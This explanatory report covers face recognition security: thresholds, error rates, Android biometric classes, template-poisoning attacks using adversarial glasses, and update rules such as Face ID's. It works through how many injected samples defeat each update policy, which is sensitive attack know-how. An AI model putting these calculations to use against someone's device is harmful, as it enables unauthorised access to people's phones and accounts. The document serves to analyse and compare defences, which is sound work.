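# Defences against poisoning, drift and adversarial inputs in face recognition systems

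## How face recognition systems store and compare faces, and where they can be attacked

A face recognition system decides whether the face in front of a camera belongs to someone it has on record. Phones unlock this way, and *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, including remote account opening at banks and identity checks at US airports. The record is usually a list of numbers that the system has computed from one or more images of the person. This record can gradually become unreliable because the person's face changes or because someone feeds the system misleading images. Even when the record is sound, a comparison can go wrong if someone shows the camera a fake or alters the image.

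### From camera image to decision

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) divides the operation of a face recognition system into four phases. In development, engineers train a neural network on a large labelled collection of faces. In enrolment, a person shows their face to the camera for the first time, and the system stores a record computed from it. In recognition, the system compares faces it sees later with the stored record. In template updating, which some systems leave out, the system adds new samples to the stored record during normal use.

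Suppose Ana enrols her face on her phone. A detector first finds her face in the camera frame. Software then aligns the picture by locating a few landmarks and rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until they fall on standard positions. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), a benchmark of image compression, uses five landmarks (the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

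The network then turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a list of numbers. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses pictures of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers. Such an embedding can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 in a space of 512 dimensions, so only its direction carries information. Training pushes the arrows for one person's images close together and those for different people apart. The arrows also group by person for people whose faces were not in the training data, so a phone maker can ship the same network to every customer.

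At enrolment the phone stores Ana's embedding, or several of them from different angles, as her template. When she next picks up the phone, it computes an embedding from the new image and measures how far that lies from the template. Write x for the new image, f for the network and t for the template. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for arrows of length 1 is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Taking distance as 1 minus similarity, the decision rule is:

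**accept if d(f(x), t) < τ**

where τ (tau) is the threshold. Many papers and products state the rule in terms of similarity and accept scores *above* a threshold, so their "high" threshold is a low τ here.

A simplified example with three numbers instead of 512 illustrates the rule. Ana's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the system receives four images.

| Image | Embedding | Similarity | Distance |
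|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, facing the camera | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| A woman who resembles Ana | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Ana, half turned away in bad light | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| A stranger | (0.8, −0.36, 0.48) | 0.19 | 0.81 |

For the top row, the sum is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.36 + 0 × 0.48 = 0.768. With τ at 0.60, the phone accepts Ana's good image and rejects the stranger, but it also accepts the lookalike and rejects Ana's badly lit image. Lowering τ to 0.50 makes it reject the lookalike, but it still rejects Ana's badly lit image. Raising τ to 0.70 makes it accept both of Ana's images, but also the lookalike. No value of τ gives the correct result for all four images, because the lookalike's face is closer to the template than Ana's badly lit image is.

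The same overlap occurs in real systems when images are poor. Diano and colleagues compared 547,519 video frames of Brazilian politicians with a collection of 70,861 official portraits. The system ranked the right portrait first for 99.97% of frames whose similarity to it was at least 0.60, and for 98.97% of those between 0.30 and 0.60. At 0.30 or below, where faces were blurred, covered or in profile, the figure was 19.10%. Some of that drop is expected because the frames were grouped by similarity. But reviewers had checked by eye that the frames in this lowest group showed the right people, and the group made up one in twenty of the total.

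### Error rates and the threshold

The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by other people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate (FRR) is the share of the right person's attempts that it wrongly refuses. Standards bodies use the related measures "false match rate" and "false non-match rate", which are calculated over single comparisons. In the toy case with τ at 0.60, one of two outsiders gets in and one of Ana's two attempts fails, so FAR and FRR are both 50%. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. It gives a single number for comparing systems, but few operators would choose to run a system at that threshold, because letting a thief in usually does more harm than asking the owner to try again.

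Operators instead set the rate of false accepts they can tolerate and accept the false rejects that result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public test of face recognition algorithms and, as Kim and colleagues note, reports one-to-one results at a false match rate of one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Measuring such a low false match rate takes many comparisons. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, notes that a popular test set has 3,000 pairs of different people, so fewer than one false match would be expected at a false match rate of 0.01%.

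An average FAR also hides differences between people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false rejects come largely from bad photography, such as underexposed images of dark-skinned people, while false accepts occur even between pristine images, because the faces are alike or because the network places one group's faces closer together than another's. One fixed threshold then gives that group more false accepts. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000, and adds that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* gives a FAR below 1 in 100,000 and an FRR below 5% for face login in Windows 10.

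All of these figures describe strangers who make no effort to fool the system. In Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, Google acknowledges that FAR is not enough to assess targeted attacks, and adds the spoof acceptance rate (SAR), the share of attempts with a fake that unlock the device. Testers enrol at least ten people, find the position in which each type of fake works best, and then make at least ten attempts per person from that position.

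Tightening the match threshold τ does little to stop spoofs, because a good photograph of Ana gives an embedding close to her own. A τ strict enough to reject the photograph would often reject Ana too. Google's test rules reflect this by counting a fake only if the system would accept it with presentation attack detection (PAD), the check for a live face, switched off. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) therefore mostly measures how well PAD works.

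### Android's three classes

Android's current compatibility requirements set limits on FAR and SAR that manufacturers must meet, and sort face, fingerprint and other biometric sensors into three classes. In the table, Level A fakes are cheap and quick to make, while Level B fakes take more skill. The last column comes from Android's *Biometrics*.

| Class | FAR | SAR overall | SAR, Level A | SAR, Level B | What it may unlock |
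|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (formerly Strong) | under 0.002% | at most 7% | at most 7% | at most 20% | Lock screen, apps, cryptographic keys |
| 2 (formerly Weak) | under 0.002% | at most 20% | at most 20% | at most 30% | Lock screen, apps |
| 1 (formerly Convenience) | under 0.002% | at most 30% | at most 30% | at most 40% | Lock screen only |

In every class, no single type of fake may succeed more than 40% of the time. A false rejection rate (FRR) below 10% is strongly recommended but not required. Only Classes 2 and 3 require matching to run in an environment that the rest of the phone cannot read or alter.

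All the classes have the same FAR limit, 1 in 50,000, so they differ in how well they resist fakes and protect the data. Even in Class 3, the permitted SAR is 3,500 times the permitted FAR. Specialists quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* objected that anything called strong should let through only about 1% of fakes. Test results are also imprecise. Google recommends testing to a margin of five percentage points, so a phone that scores 7% may have a true rate from 2% to 12%.

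### One identity or many, phone or server

Unlocking a phone is an example of verification, in which the system compares the new image with the template of one claimed identity. Identification searches a collection of templates, called a gallery, for the best match. Police use it to find out who is in a photograph.

A threshold that produces few false matches when comparing two faces can produce many when searching a large gallery. If a search consists of N independent comparisons, each with false match rate p, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a search through 12 million people, the size of the largest gallery in NIST's test according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, would return about twelve wrong people on average. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not follow this formula. It therefore counts errors per search. The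 false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return somebody, and the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people inside it that fail to return them above the threshold. Windows Hello has the same problem on a smaller scale when several people share a computer, and Microsoft tightens the threshold as more of them enrol.

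Patrick Grother of NIST distinguishes two ways of using a search. In "lights out" identification, the system acts on any score past the threshold with no human involved. An investigator may instead set no threshold and review the top candidates herself, which catches some false matches but takes time.

An attacker's options also depend on where the matching happens. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, an iPhone's camera captures a depth map and infrared images, signs them digitally and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip that stores the templates and makes the comparison. Apps receive only a pass or fail result. With a cloud service such as Amazon Rekognition, the customer enrols a face on the provider's system, sends in later images and gets back a confidence score for each. An attacker generally needs physical access to the phone, which holds only one or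 two people's templates. A cloud server holds many people's templates and can be queried remotely, and an attacker can use the scores to see how close each attempt came. Kim and colleagues needed only 100 such scores per person to get images accepted as that person in 92.8% of cases on Rekognition, even with the threshold at 99, the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

### Five ways to fail

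Apart from τ, the decision rule has three parts that can go wrong: the image x, the template t and the network f.

Natural changes in a person's face cancause recognition errors without any attack. If Ana ages or starts wearing heavy glasses, her new embeddings drift away from her unchanged template and her FRR rises. The remedy is to update the template, which Face ID does during ordinary use, as Apple's *Facial matching security* describes.

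In template poisoning, an attacker exploits updating by presenting samples to the camera that the system accepts and learns from, until the template has moved far enough to match his own face. He never accesses the storage directly. Lovisotto and colleagues stress that the attack can go unnoticed, because Ana's phone still opens for her and she has no reason to enrol again. Once the template has moved, the attacker needs no disguise.

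In template replacement, the attacker bypasses the camera and writes a foreign template straight into storage, which requires first breaking into the device or the server. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore assume that their attacker cannot do this. Google's guidance to phone makers covers a simple version, in which the attacker copies a template file from another phone or another user. The phone should use its own key to sign each template together with the file's location and the user's identifiers, so that a copied file does not work.

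In an attack with a fake or adversarial input, the stored template and the network are intact, but the image is false. The input may be a mask held up to the camera, a video fed in place of the camera's signal (an injection attack), or an image altered so that the network misjudges whose face it shows (an adversarial example). The attacker has to repeat the deception for each comparison. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish impersonation, where the attacker tries to pass as someone else, for example to unlock a stolen phone, from obfuscation, where the attacker tries to avoid being recognised, for example because he is on a police watchlist.

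Poisoned training data corrupts the network before anyone enrols. Someone who can add images to the training set may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen face or object, in every device that runs the network. Kilany and Mahfouz use "poisoning" only for attacks on training data, while Lovisotto and colleagues also use it for attacks on templates, so the meaning depends on the paper.

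The failures can combine. The template poisoning that Lovisotto and colleagues studied uses adversarial examples as its samples, so an input check may stop it before the system applies any update rule.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural change in the face | Genuine images x move away from t | Template updates |
| Template poisoning through the camera | t moves towards the attacker | Stricter update rules, such as asking for a PIN first; detection of poisoned updates |
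| Template replacement in storage | The attacker overwrites t | Template isolation; encrypted and signed templates |
| Fake or adversarial input | x is false for one comparison | PAD and other input checks; adversarial training; lockout after failed attempts |
| Poisoned training data | f contains a backdoor | Screening of training data and trained models |

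## Why templates are updated, and how updating lets an attacker in

Updating a template keeps it current as a person's face changes, but it also lets an attacker alter the template through the camera. The benefit of updating depends partly on how quickly accuracy falls as the enrolment photo ages.

### How much accuracy falls with time

Current algorithms can recognise many adults from photographs more than ten years old. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. A photo from 2021 still returned the portrait as the top match. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. Accuracy has also improved well beyond matching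 older photographs. Grother, Ngan and Watson report in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that one US developer's algorithms missed 28% of genuine pairs in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023, at a false match rate of one in a million.

Teenagers are much harder to recognise years later. NIST ran 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million people, using photographs of arriving air travellers taken 10 to 15 years apart. Among people first photographed as young teenagers, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males after ten years. Accuracy was best between the ages of 30 and 60. Misses by a Panasonic algorithm rose only slowly between the tenth year and the fifteenth. Grother and colleagues add that some algorithms did much better than others on this test.

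*Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) also found that similarity scores fell gradually as days passed since the first photo. This happened with both commercial and open-source algorithms, but at clearly different rates. Earlier advice assumed a steeper decline. In 2017, Biometric Update's *MSU researchers investigate how aging can affect facial recognition systems* reported that accuracy could drop once photographs were more than six years apart, and quoted a Michigan police manager who wanted new photographs every four to five years.

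For young children, a template can go out of date within months. *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026) compared enrolment photos with photos from six later sessions over two years. The best result at a FAR of 0.1% came at the first follow-up, when the MagFace network accepted only 47.55% of genuine attempts. Accuracy was similar at the next session, then fell more sharply. Older children change more slowly. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) followed children for up to eight years and found a noticeable drop in accuracy more than four years after enrolment. Accuracy also depends heavily on the network. Slides from April 2025 on NIST's website report that, on one collection of children's photographs with gaps of up to three years, FaceNet accepted 84.55% of genuine attempts at a FAR of 0.1%,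 and the newer ArcFace accepted 99.38%.

There is less evidence for very long gaps between photographs. According to Biometric Update, NIST's one-to-one test ranks algorithms separately on police photographs taken at least 12 years apart. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, announced plans to test gaps of more than 20 years, along with ages 0 to 18.

All these tests compare a new photo with an old one that nobody has replaced, as a passport office or police force might. Those organisations can deal with ageing by taking a new photo. Few people keep a phone for ten years, so an adult's phone template seldom gets old enough for ageing to matter much. Quicker changes matter more on phones, such as the changes in viewing angle, lighting, facial hair and accessories that Lovisotto and colleagues list alongside age. Updating saves the owner from enrolling again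 after such a change, which is convenient, but a smaller benefit than the figures for teenagers might suggest.

### How a system updates its own templates

The simplest method is self-update, in which the system adds a new sample to the stored template if the two match closely. This update is unsupervised, meaning it relies on the face match alone, with no PIN or other proof of identity.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), describe a version in which the template is a single average, c, of n enrolment samples. A new sample x has to pass one threshold for the system to accept it and another, usually stricter, for the system to learn from it. Learning then moves the average a small step towards the new sample:

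**new c = c + (x − c)/n**

If n is 10, the average moves a tenth of the way. The value of n after that depends on the update policy, and there are two common choices.

A system can keep every accepted sample, which researchers call an infinite window. As n grows by one with each update, every new sample counts for less than the one before. After a thousand updates, the average moves only about a thousandth of the way towards a new sample. The template is then stable, but it follows changes in Ana's face very slowly.

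Alternatively, the system can use a finite window, which holds a fixed number of samples and discards the oldest whenever a new one is added. The template keeps adapting at the same pace for as long as Ana uses the phone, and eventually none of her enrolment samples remain.

A system can compare a new image with the nearest stored sample instead of with the average of all the samples. This suits someone who wears glasses only on some days, because her samples may form two separate groups and the average may fall in the gap between them.

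Whichever rule the system uses, it compares each new sample with the current template. When the template changes, so does the range of faces that the system will accept and learn from. A series of small changes, each acceptable when it happens, can therefore shift the template until it matches a face that the original template would have rejected.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose that each face is a point on a number line. Ana enrols with ten samples, all at 0. The phone accepts and learns from any sample less than 1.0 away from her template. The attacker's face is at 1.8, so the phone refuses him. But suppose he can disguise his face to land anywhere on the line. He presents a series of samples, each just inside the limit.

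If the phone keeps every sample and compares new images with the average, his first sample lands at about 1.0. The average of the eleven samples is then 1/11, or 0.09. His next sample can land at 1.09, which moves the average by 1/12, to 0.17. The steps keep shrinking, and after twelve injections the average is 0.76 and his bare face is still 1.04 away. The thirteenth moves the average to 0.81, so his bare face is 0.99 away and the phone accepts him.

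If the phone discards the oldest sample each time, every injection also removes one of Ana's samples. The average moves to 0.10, 0.21, 0.33, 0.46, 0.61, 0.77 and then 0.95, so seven injections are enough. The steps get longer because each new sample is further out, while the sample it replaces is still one of Ana's at 0.

If the phone compares new images with the nearest stored sample, a single injected sample at 1.0 is enough to let the attacker in. The attacker's bare face is 0.8 away from the injected sample, and Ana's ten genuine samples don't affect the result.

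| Update policy and matching rule | Injections until the phone accepts the attacker's bare face | Ana's distance from the template at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all samples, compare with the average | 13 | 0.81 |
| Discard the oldest, compare with the average | 7 | 0.95 |
| Keep all samples, compare with the nearest | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases the phone still opens for Ana, so she notices nothing. But if the phone has dropped its oldest samples, she is close to the limit. If the attacker then unlocks the phone once with his bare face and the phone learns from it, the average moves to 1.13 and the phone locks Ana out. If the phone keeps every sample, he would have to do this six times, without Ana unlocking it in between, before the average passed 1.0.

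Ordinary use also affects the two policies differently. If Ana has already unlocked the phone 90 times and it has kept every sample, the template holds 100 samples and the attacker needs 124 injections instead of 13. A phone that discards old samples gives her no such protection, because it never holds more than ten. But if the attacker stops after his seventh injection, Ana's next ten unlocks replace everything he added. A phone that keeps every sample never removes his, although Ana's later unlocks slowly move the average back towards her.

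### The first attacks on face templates

Biggio and his colleagues at the University of Cagliari were, to their knowledge, the first to show this weakness in biometric systems. They adapted the mathematics from research on anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data look like and flag the rest. Let D be the distance between the attacker's average and the victim's, and let d be the greatest distance at which the system still learns from a sample. The most efficient attack moves along the straight line between the two faces and goes the full distance d each time. If the system keeps everything, the k-th injection moves the average by d/(n + k). Adding up these shrinking steps gives a logarithm, so the number of injections needed to bring the average all the way to the attacker grows exponentially with D. With a fixed window, every step has the same length and the number grows only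 in proportion to D. The minimum numbers are:

**keep all samples: n(e^(D/d) − 1)**

**fixed window: n × D/d**

In the example, the minimum is 51 injections if the system keeps every sample and 18 if it uses a fixed window. Both figures are higher than those in the table because they are for a complete takeover, and the phone starts to accept the attacker long before that. The fixed window in Biggio and colleagues' paper removes one sample's worth of the current average rather than the oldest sample, so every injection moves the template by exactly d/n. With this method, the attacker in the example would need nine injections instead of seven.

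They tested the attack on an early type of system, which uses principal component analysis to describe each face as a mixture of a few standard patterns. They photographed 40 people 60 times each with a webcam, in two sessions about two weeks apart, and averaged ten images per person to make the templates. Then they let every person attack every other, which gave 1,560 pairs. With the fixed window, most attackers had completely replaced the victim's template after 10 to 20 samples. After five samples, the system accepted the attacker's own face in 10% to 20% of attempts, up from about 1%, and still accepted the victim almost as often as before. After ten, it accepted the attacker about half the time for most victims, but often refused the victim.

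Keeping every sample made a complete takeover much slower, but the attacker's chances still rose significantly in the first few steps. Starting with five enrolment images instead of ten halved the number of injections needed under both policies, as the formulas predict.

A strict update threshold did not prevent any of this. Biggio and colleagues set it so high that no impostor in their tuning images passed it. In ordinary use, most people had no genuine image similar enough to trigger an update either, so the threshold removed most of the benefit of updating in this system. The attacker still got through because, unlike Ana, he knew where the threshold was and could place his samples just inside it.

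The experiment favoured the attacker in other ways. He knew the victim's template, the thresholds and the update policy exactly, and the victim never used the system during the attack. The recogniser was also weak, and accepted several of its own users less than half the time before any attack. A follow-up paper, *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013), dropped some of these assumptions. The attack still worked on systems that stored several templates per person, with different matching methods and with more realistic limits on what the attacker knew. But the systems attacked were of a kind that neural networks would soon replace.

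### The attack on deep networks

Lovisotto and colleagues repeated the test on neural networks and gave the attacker fewer advantages. He has a single photo of the victim, does not know the stored template, and must appear in front of the camera in person. They criticise earlier studies for letting the attacker submit any image, since he could then submit a picture of the victim and would not need to poison anything. Their attacker instead wears coloured glasses that change how the network encodes his face, with a new pair for each injection.

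The system learns only from samples that pass the match, so the attacker's first injected sample already unlocks the phone. Further injections let him unlock it later without the glasses.

The experiment used photographs of 500 people. It used 100 people to set the thresholds and drew 1,000 random pairs of attacker and victim from the other 400. Each victim enrolled with ten samples, and the system kept every sample it accepted. The experiment used the same pairs for all three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) and all three matching methods: distance to the average, distance to the nearest stored sample, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the victim's samples. Each method ran once with all samples weighted equally and once with recent samples weighted more, the newest almost 150 times as much as the oldest. An attack succeeded if the system accepted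 at least half of the attacker's photographs *without* the glasses.

The table gives the share of successful attacks when the attacker knows the network. Each range covers the three networks.

| Matching method | Weight of samples | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average | Recent count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest sample | Equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
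| Nearest sample | Recent count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Support vector machine | Equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Support vector machine | Recent count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

Within ten injections, 71% of attackers succeeded against even the most resistant combination. These figures include failed attempts, though about four in five samples were accepted on the first try.

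The methods rank in the same order as in the one-dimensional example. Comparing with the nearest sample is by far the weakest, and a plain average resists the attack longest. The study did not test a system that discards its oldest samples, but giving them very little weight has a similar effect. For the average, this raised the attacker's success rate after three injections from at most 20% to at least 55%. For the support vector machine, however, extra weight on recent samples helped the attacker at first but lowered the success rate after ten injections.

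The example needed 13 injections against a plain average, but most real attacks needed ten or fewer, probably mainly because the attacker started closer to the target. Embeddings of unrelated people are roughly at right angles, and two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart in a straight line. The threshold for FaceNet with a plain average was 0.959, so a typical attacker starts about 1.5 thresholds away, rather than the 1.8 used in the example. With these numbers, the example takes seven injections, which is consistent with success rates of 9% after three injections and 77% after ten.

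The victim's false reject rate hardly changed during the attack. In the earlier work by Biggio's group, it had passed 40% after five injected samples and 90% after ten. Lovisotto and colleagues attributed the difference to their larger enrolment set, ten samples instead of five, and to the update policy, since a system that discards old samples gradually removes the victim from her own template. They kept every sample because they judged this closer to products such as Face ID, and left a proper comparison of the policies to future work. The finding that victims notice nothing therefore applies to systems that keep old samples. If a system keeps only recent samples, an attacker who injects too many of his own may lock the owner out, and she would then probably enrol again, which would erase his changes to the template.

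An attacker who does not know the network does much worse. When he prepared his samples on one network and used them against another, about 15% of attacks succeeded within ten injections, and the rate ranged from 5% to 30% depending on the pair of networks and the matching method. For 85% of the pairs the attacker never produced a sample that the system would accept, and only 2% failed because ten injections were too few. The first impersonation is therefore the hard part, and once it works the attack usually succeeds. Even the 15% rate depends on some access to the target, because the attacker could practise beforehand on the same kind of system with other people's templates. Better methods could also raise the rate. Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon Rekognition also worked without knowledge of the network, but it relied on similarity scores, which a phone does not give out.

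The study used software to draw the glasses onto existing photographs and fed the altered pictures straight to the network. A real attacker would have to make the glasses and wear them in front of a camera, where the light, the angle of the head and errors in the printed colours would shift the embedding. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning needs finer control than ordinary impersonation, because its success depends on each sample's exact distance from the template. The simulated systems also had no check for a live face and no depth camera. The success rates therefore show how easily misleading samples can alter a template once they reach it, but they probably overstate how often an attacker's samples would reach the template on a real phone.

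The researchers also used loose thresholds. They set them at the equal error rate, which was between 0.9% and 3.0%, or 450 to 1,500 times the FAR that Android allows. A stricter threshold forces the attacker to take shorter steps, and how much this helps depends on the update policy. If the limit in the one-dimensional example drops from 1.0 to 0.5, the attacker needs 131 injections instead of 13 against a phone that keeps every sample and uses the average. The number rises from 7 to 16 if the phone discards its oldest samples, and from 1 to 3 if it compares only against the nearest sample.

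## Rules for deciding which new samples may change a template

Lowering the threshold slows a poisoning attack, but it also makes the phone reject Ana more often. A designer can instead leave the unlocking threshold unchanged and restrict changes to the template. The phone can keep the template fixed, require a PIN before an update, or require a closer match for updates than for unlocking. It can also delete added samples after a while, or keep the enrolment samples permanently and limit the weight given to later ones.

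### Never updating, and updating only after a PIN

If a phone never updates its template during ordinary use, nothing an attacker shows the camera can change the template. When the owner's face changes, they have to enrol again, and the phone should ask for their PIN first. Until they re-enrol, the phone rejects them more often, and they have to work out why and find the right setting.

Enrolling again usually erases the old template, which is inconvenient for a user who wears glasses only on some days. Some systems therefore let the user store a second template, but each extra template gives strangers another chance to match. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry body that sets login standards, applies the formula for gallery searches to people who enrol several fingers, counting each template as one comparison. At Android's FAR limit of 1 in 50,000,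 three templates would give a combined rate of about 1 in 16,700. The real increase should be smaller for faces, because two templates of one face have more in common than two different fingers, so a stranger who fails to match one will usually fail to match the other.

With a supervised update, the phone uses a new sample to update the template only after the user has entered a PIN or password. A disguised attacker without the PIN may still unlock the phone, but his sample isn't added to the template, so he needs the disguise again next time. The rule doesn't protect against someone who knows the PIN, because entering it doesn't prove whose face is in front of the camera.

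Asking for a PIN after a failed match adds little effort, since the user has to type it then anyway. The user's face at that moment is one that the template does not yet cover, so it is a useful sample to learn from. Lovisotto and colleagues, however, consider unsupervised updates better for usability because they need no extra action from the user.

### Limits on learning in the one-dimensional example

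In the example, Ana's ten enrolment samples lie at 0, the attacker's face is at 1.8, and the phone accepts and learns from any sample within 1.0 of the template. Suppose the phone still unlocks for samples within 1.0 but learns only from those within 0.5. If it keeps every sample and compares new ones with the average, the attacker needs 42 injections instead of 13. If it discards the oldest sample each time, he needs 11 instead of 7, and if it compares new samples with the nearest stored one, he needs 2 instead of 1.

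Current systems generally use the same threshold for accepting a face and for updating the template, according to Lovisotto and colleagues, so that the template keeps up with the user. A stricter threshold for updates excludes the samples that best show how a face has changed, as it did for most users in Biggio and colleagues' webcam experiment. If a new hairstyle and glasses suddenly move Ana's face to a distance of 0.7 from her template, the phone unlocks but never updates the template to match her new look, and a further change of 0.3 locks her out.

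Another weakness is that the stricter limit still moves with the template. A fixed reference point removes this weakness. The phone stores the enrolled centre (the average of the enrolment samples) and learns from a sample only if it also lies within 1.0 of that centre. The attacker can then inject samples no further out than 1.0. After 40 injections, the template holds ten samples at 0 and 40 at 1.0. Its average is then 0.80, which puts his bare face exactly on the limit, and one more injection lets him in.

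The attacker succeeds because his samples eventually outnumber Ana's. The phone can prevent this by giving the enrolment samples at least half the total weight, however many others arrive. With both rules in force, the average can never pass 0.5, and the attacker's face stays at least 1.3 away. The weight rule is not enough by itself, because without the fixed reference point each injected sample can lie a little further out than the one before, and the attacker is accepted after 28 samples.

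More generally, suppose that the enrolment samples keep at least a share w of the weight, and that the phone learns only within a distance r of the enrolled centre. The average can then move by at most (1 − w) × r, and the phone will never accept a face that is further from the enrolled centre than:

**τ + (1 − w) × r**

With the numbers above, the limit is 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5 thresholds. This leaves little margin, because a typical stranger is about 1.5 thresholds away according to the FaceNet figures in the previous section. Giving enrolment three quarters of the weight would lower the limit to 1.25.

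Neither rule protects a phone that compares new images with the nearest stored sample. An injected sample at 1.0 satisfies the distance rule and lets the attacker in, as before. Weights have no effect because the phone never computes an average.

Expiry limits how long an added sample counts. Suppose the phone keeps the ten enrolment samples permanently and deletes each addition after five further matches. It never holds more than five additions, which make up at most a third of the template, so the attacker cannot push the average past 0.5. If he stops, Ana's next five unlocks remove everything he added.

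The attacker still needs only one injection to get past a nearest-sample matcher. Each time he then unlocks the phone with his bare face, the phone can add that face to the template again, so he keeps access as long as he returns within five matches. Adding the fixed reference point prevents this because his bare face, at a distance of 1.8, is too far from the enrolled centre to be added. He then has to use the disguise again whenever his last injected sample expires.

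The table compares the rules for a phone that otherwise keeps every sample. The last column shows how far Ana's face could gradually move from where she enrolled before a phone that compares samples with the average refused her for good.

| Rule for learning | Injections needed, average | Injections needed, nearest sample | Furthest Ana's face can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learn | Attack fails | Attack fails | 1.0 |
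| Learn from every accepted sample | 13 | 1 | No fixed limit |
| Learn only within 0.5 of the template | 42 | 2 | No fixed limit |
| Learn only within 1.0 of the enrolled centre | 41 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Enrolment keeps at least half the weight | 28 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Both of the previous two rules | Attack fails | 1 | 1.5 |
| Keep enrolment samples and the five newest additions | Attack fails | 1, then renewals | 1.5 |

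A limit that prevents the phone from ever accepting the attacker at 1.8 also prevents it from accepting Ana there if her face changes that much. These rules depend only on where a sample lies, and a long series of small genuine changes can look just like a long series of injected ones. The limit causes the most trouble for people whose faces change most, such as growing children or someone recovering from facial surgery. They need a way to get past it with other proof of identity, either a PIN before the update or a fresh enrolment.

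### How Face ID updates its templates

Face ID combines expiry with a passcode rule. Apple says that how well the face matches determines what Face ID learns when someone picks up an iPhone.

- **The face matches.** The phone opens without a passcode. If the quality of the new sample is good enough, the phone may add it to the stored data, use it for a finite number of further matches and then discard it. This is an unsupervised update.
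- **The face narrowly fails, and the user enters the passcode at once.** The phone takes another capture and adds the result to the stored data. It discards this addition when the user stops matching against it, after a finite number of matches, or when the user resets Face ID.
- **The face fails by a wider margin.** The phone adds nothing, even if the correct passcode follows.

Apple says Face ID adapts automatically to make-up and growing facial hair, but requires the passcode after someone shaves off a full beard. The passcode rule therefore helps people whose faces have changed suddenly, provided the new face is still fairly close to the stored one. Anyone whose face has changed more than that has to enrol again.

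The extra capture also helps keep an attacker's face out of the template. Suppose an attacker narrowly fails to unlock Ana's phone and puts it down, and Ana then picks it up and types her passcode. If the phone used the failed image, it would add the attacker's face to her template. Because it takes a new picture after the passcode, it should add Ana's face instead.

The rules have changed little since the iPhone X came out. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) describes the same two kinds of update, but joins the conditions for discarding a passcode-approved addition with "and" where the current text has "or", so it is unclear whether phones at that time discarded such data as soon as the owner stopped matching against it. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (December 2025) confirms that the phone still updates its data after a successful match and after a close match followed by the passcode.

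An attacker who lacks the passcode can still try to exploit the unsupervised updates. Apple mentions sample quality as a condition for learning after a match, but does not mention requiring a closer match than the one needed to unlock the phone. If a disguised attacker passes the liveness checks and unlocks the phone, the phone may learn from his sample and use it until it expires. Samples did not expire in the simulation by Lovisotto and colleagues, so its success rates after ten injections do not apply directly to an iPhone.

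Apple does not publish enough detail to show how much expiry helps. It does not give the number of matches, the number of additions a phone can hold at once, or the margin that counts as a narrow failure. It also does not say whether Face ID compares a new face with an average or with the nearest stored sample. In the example, that choice determined whether the attack failed or succeeded with a single injection. Apple lists enrolment data separately from data added later, which would fit a design that keeps the enrolment samples permanently, but it does not say whether it keeps them or how much weight they carry.

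### The relatives who opened each other's phones

In November 2017, within two weeks of the iPhone X's release, several families reported that relatives could unlock each other's phones. Two of these cases are relevant to the update rules, and they have different explanations.

A video on Reddit showed Face ID rejecting a phone owner's brother, then unlocking the phone for him once he had put on black-rimmed glasses. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) first treated this as a plain recognition error. The brothers then explained in a second video that Face ID had at first rejected the second brother, but began to accept him after several failed attempts, each followed by the correct passcode.

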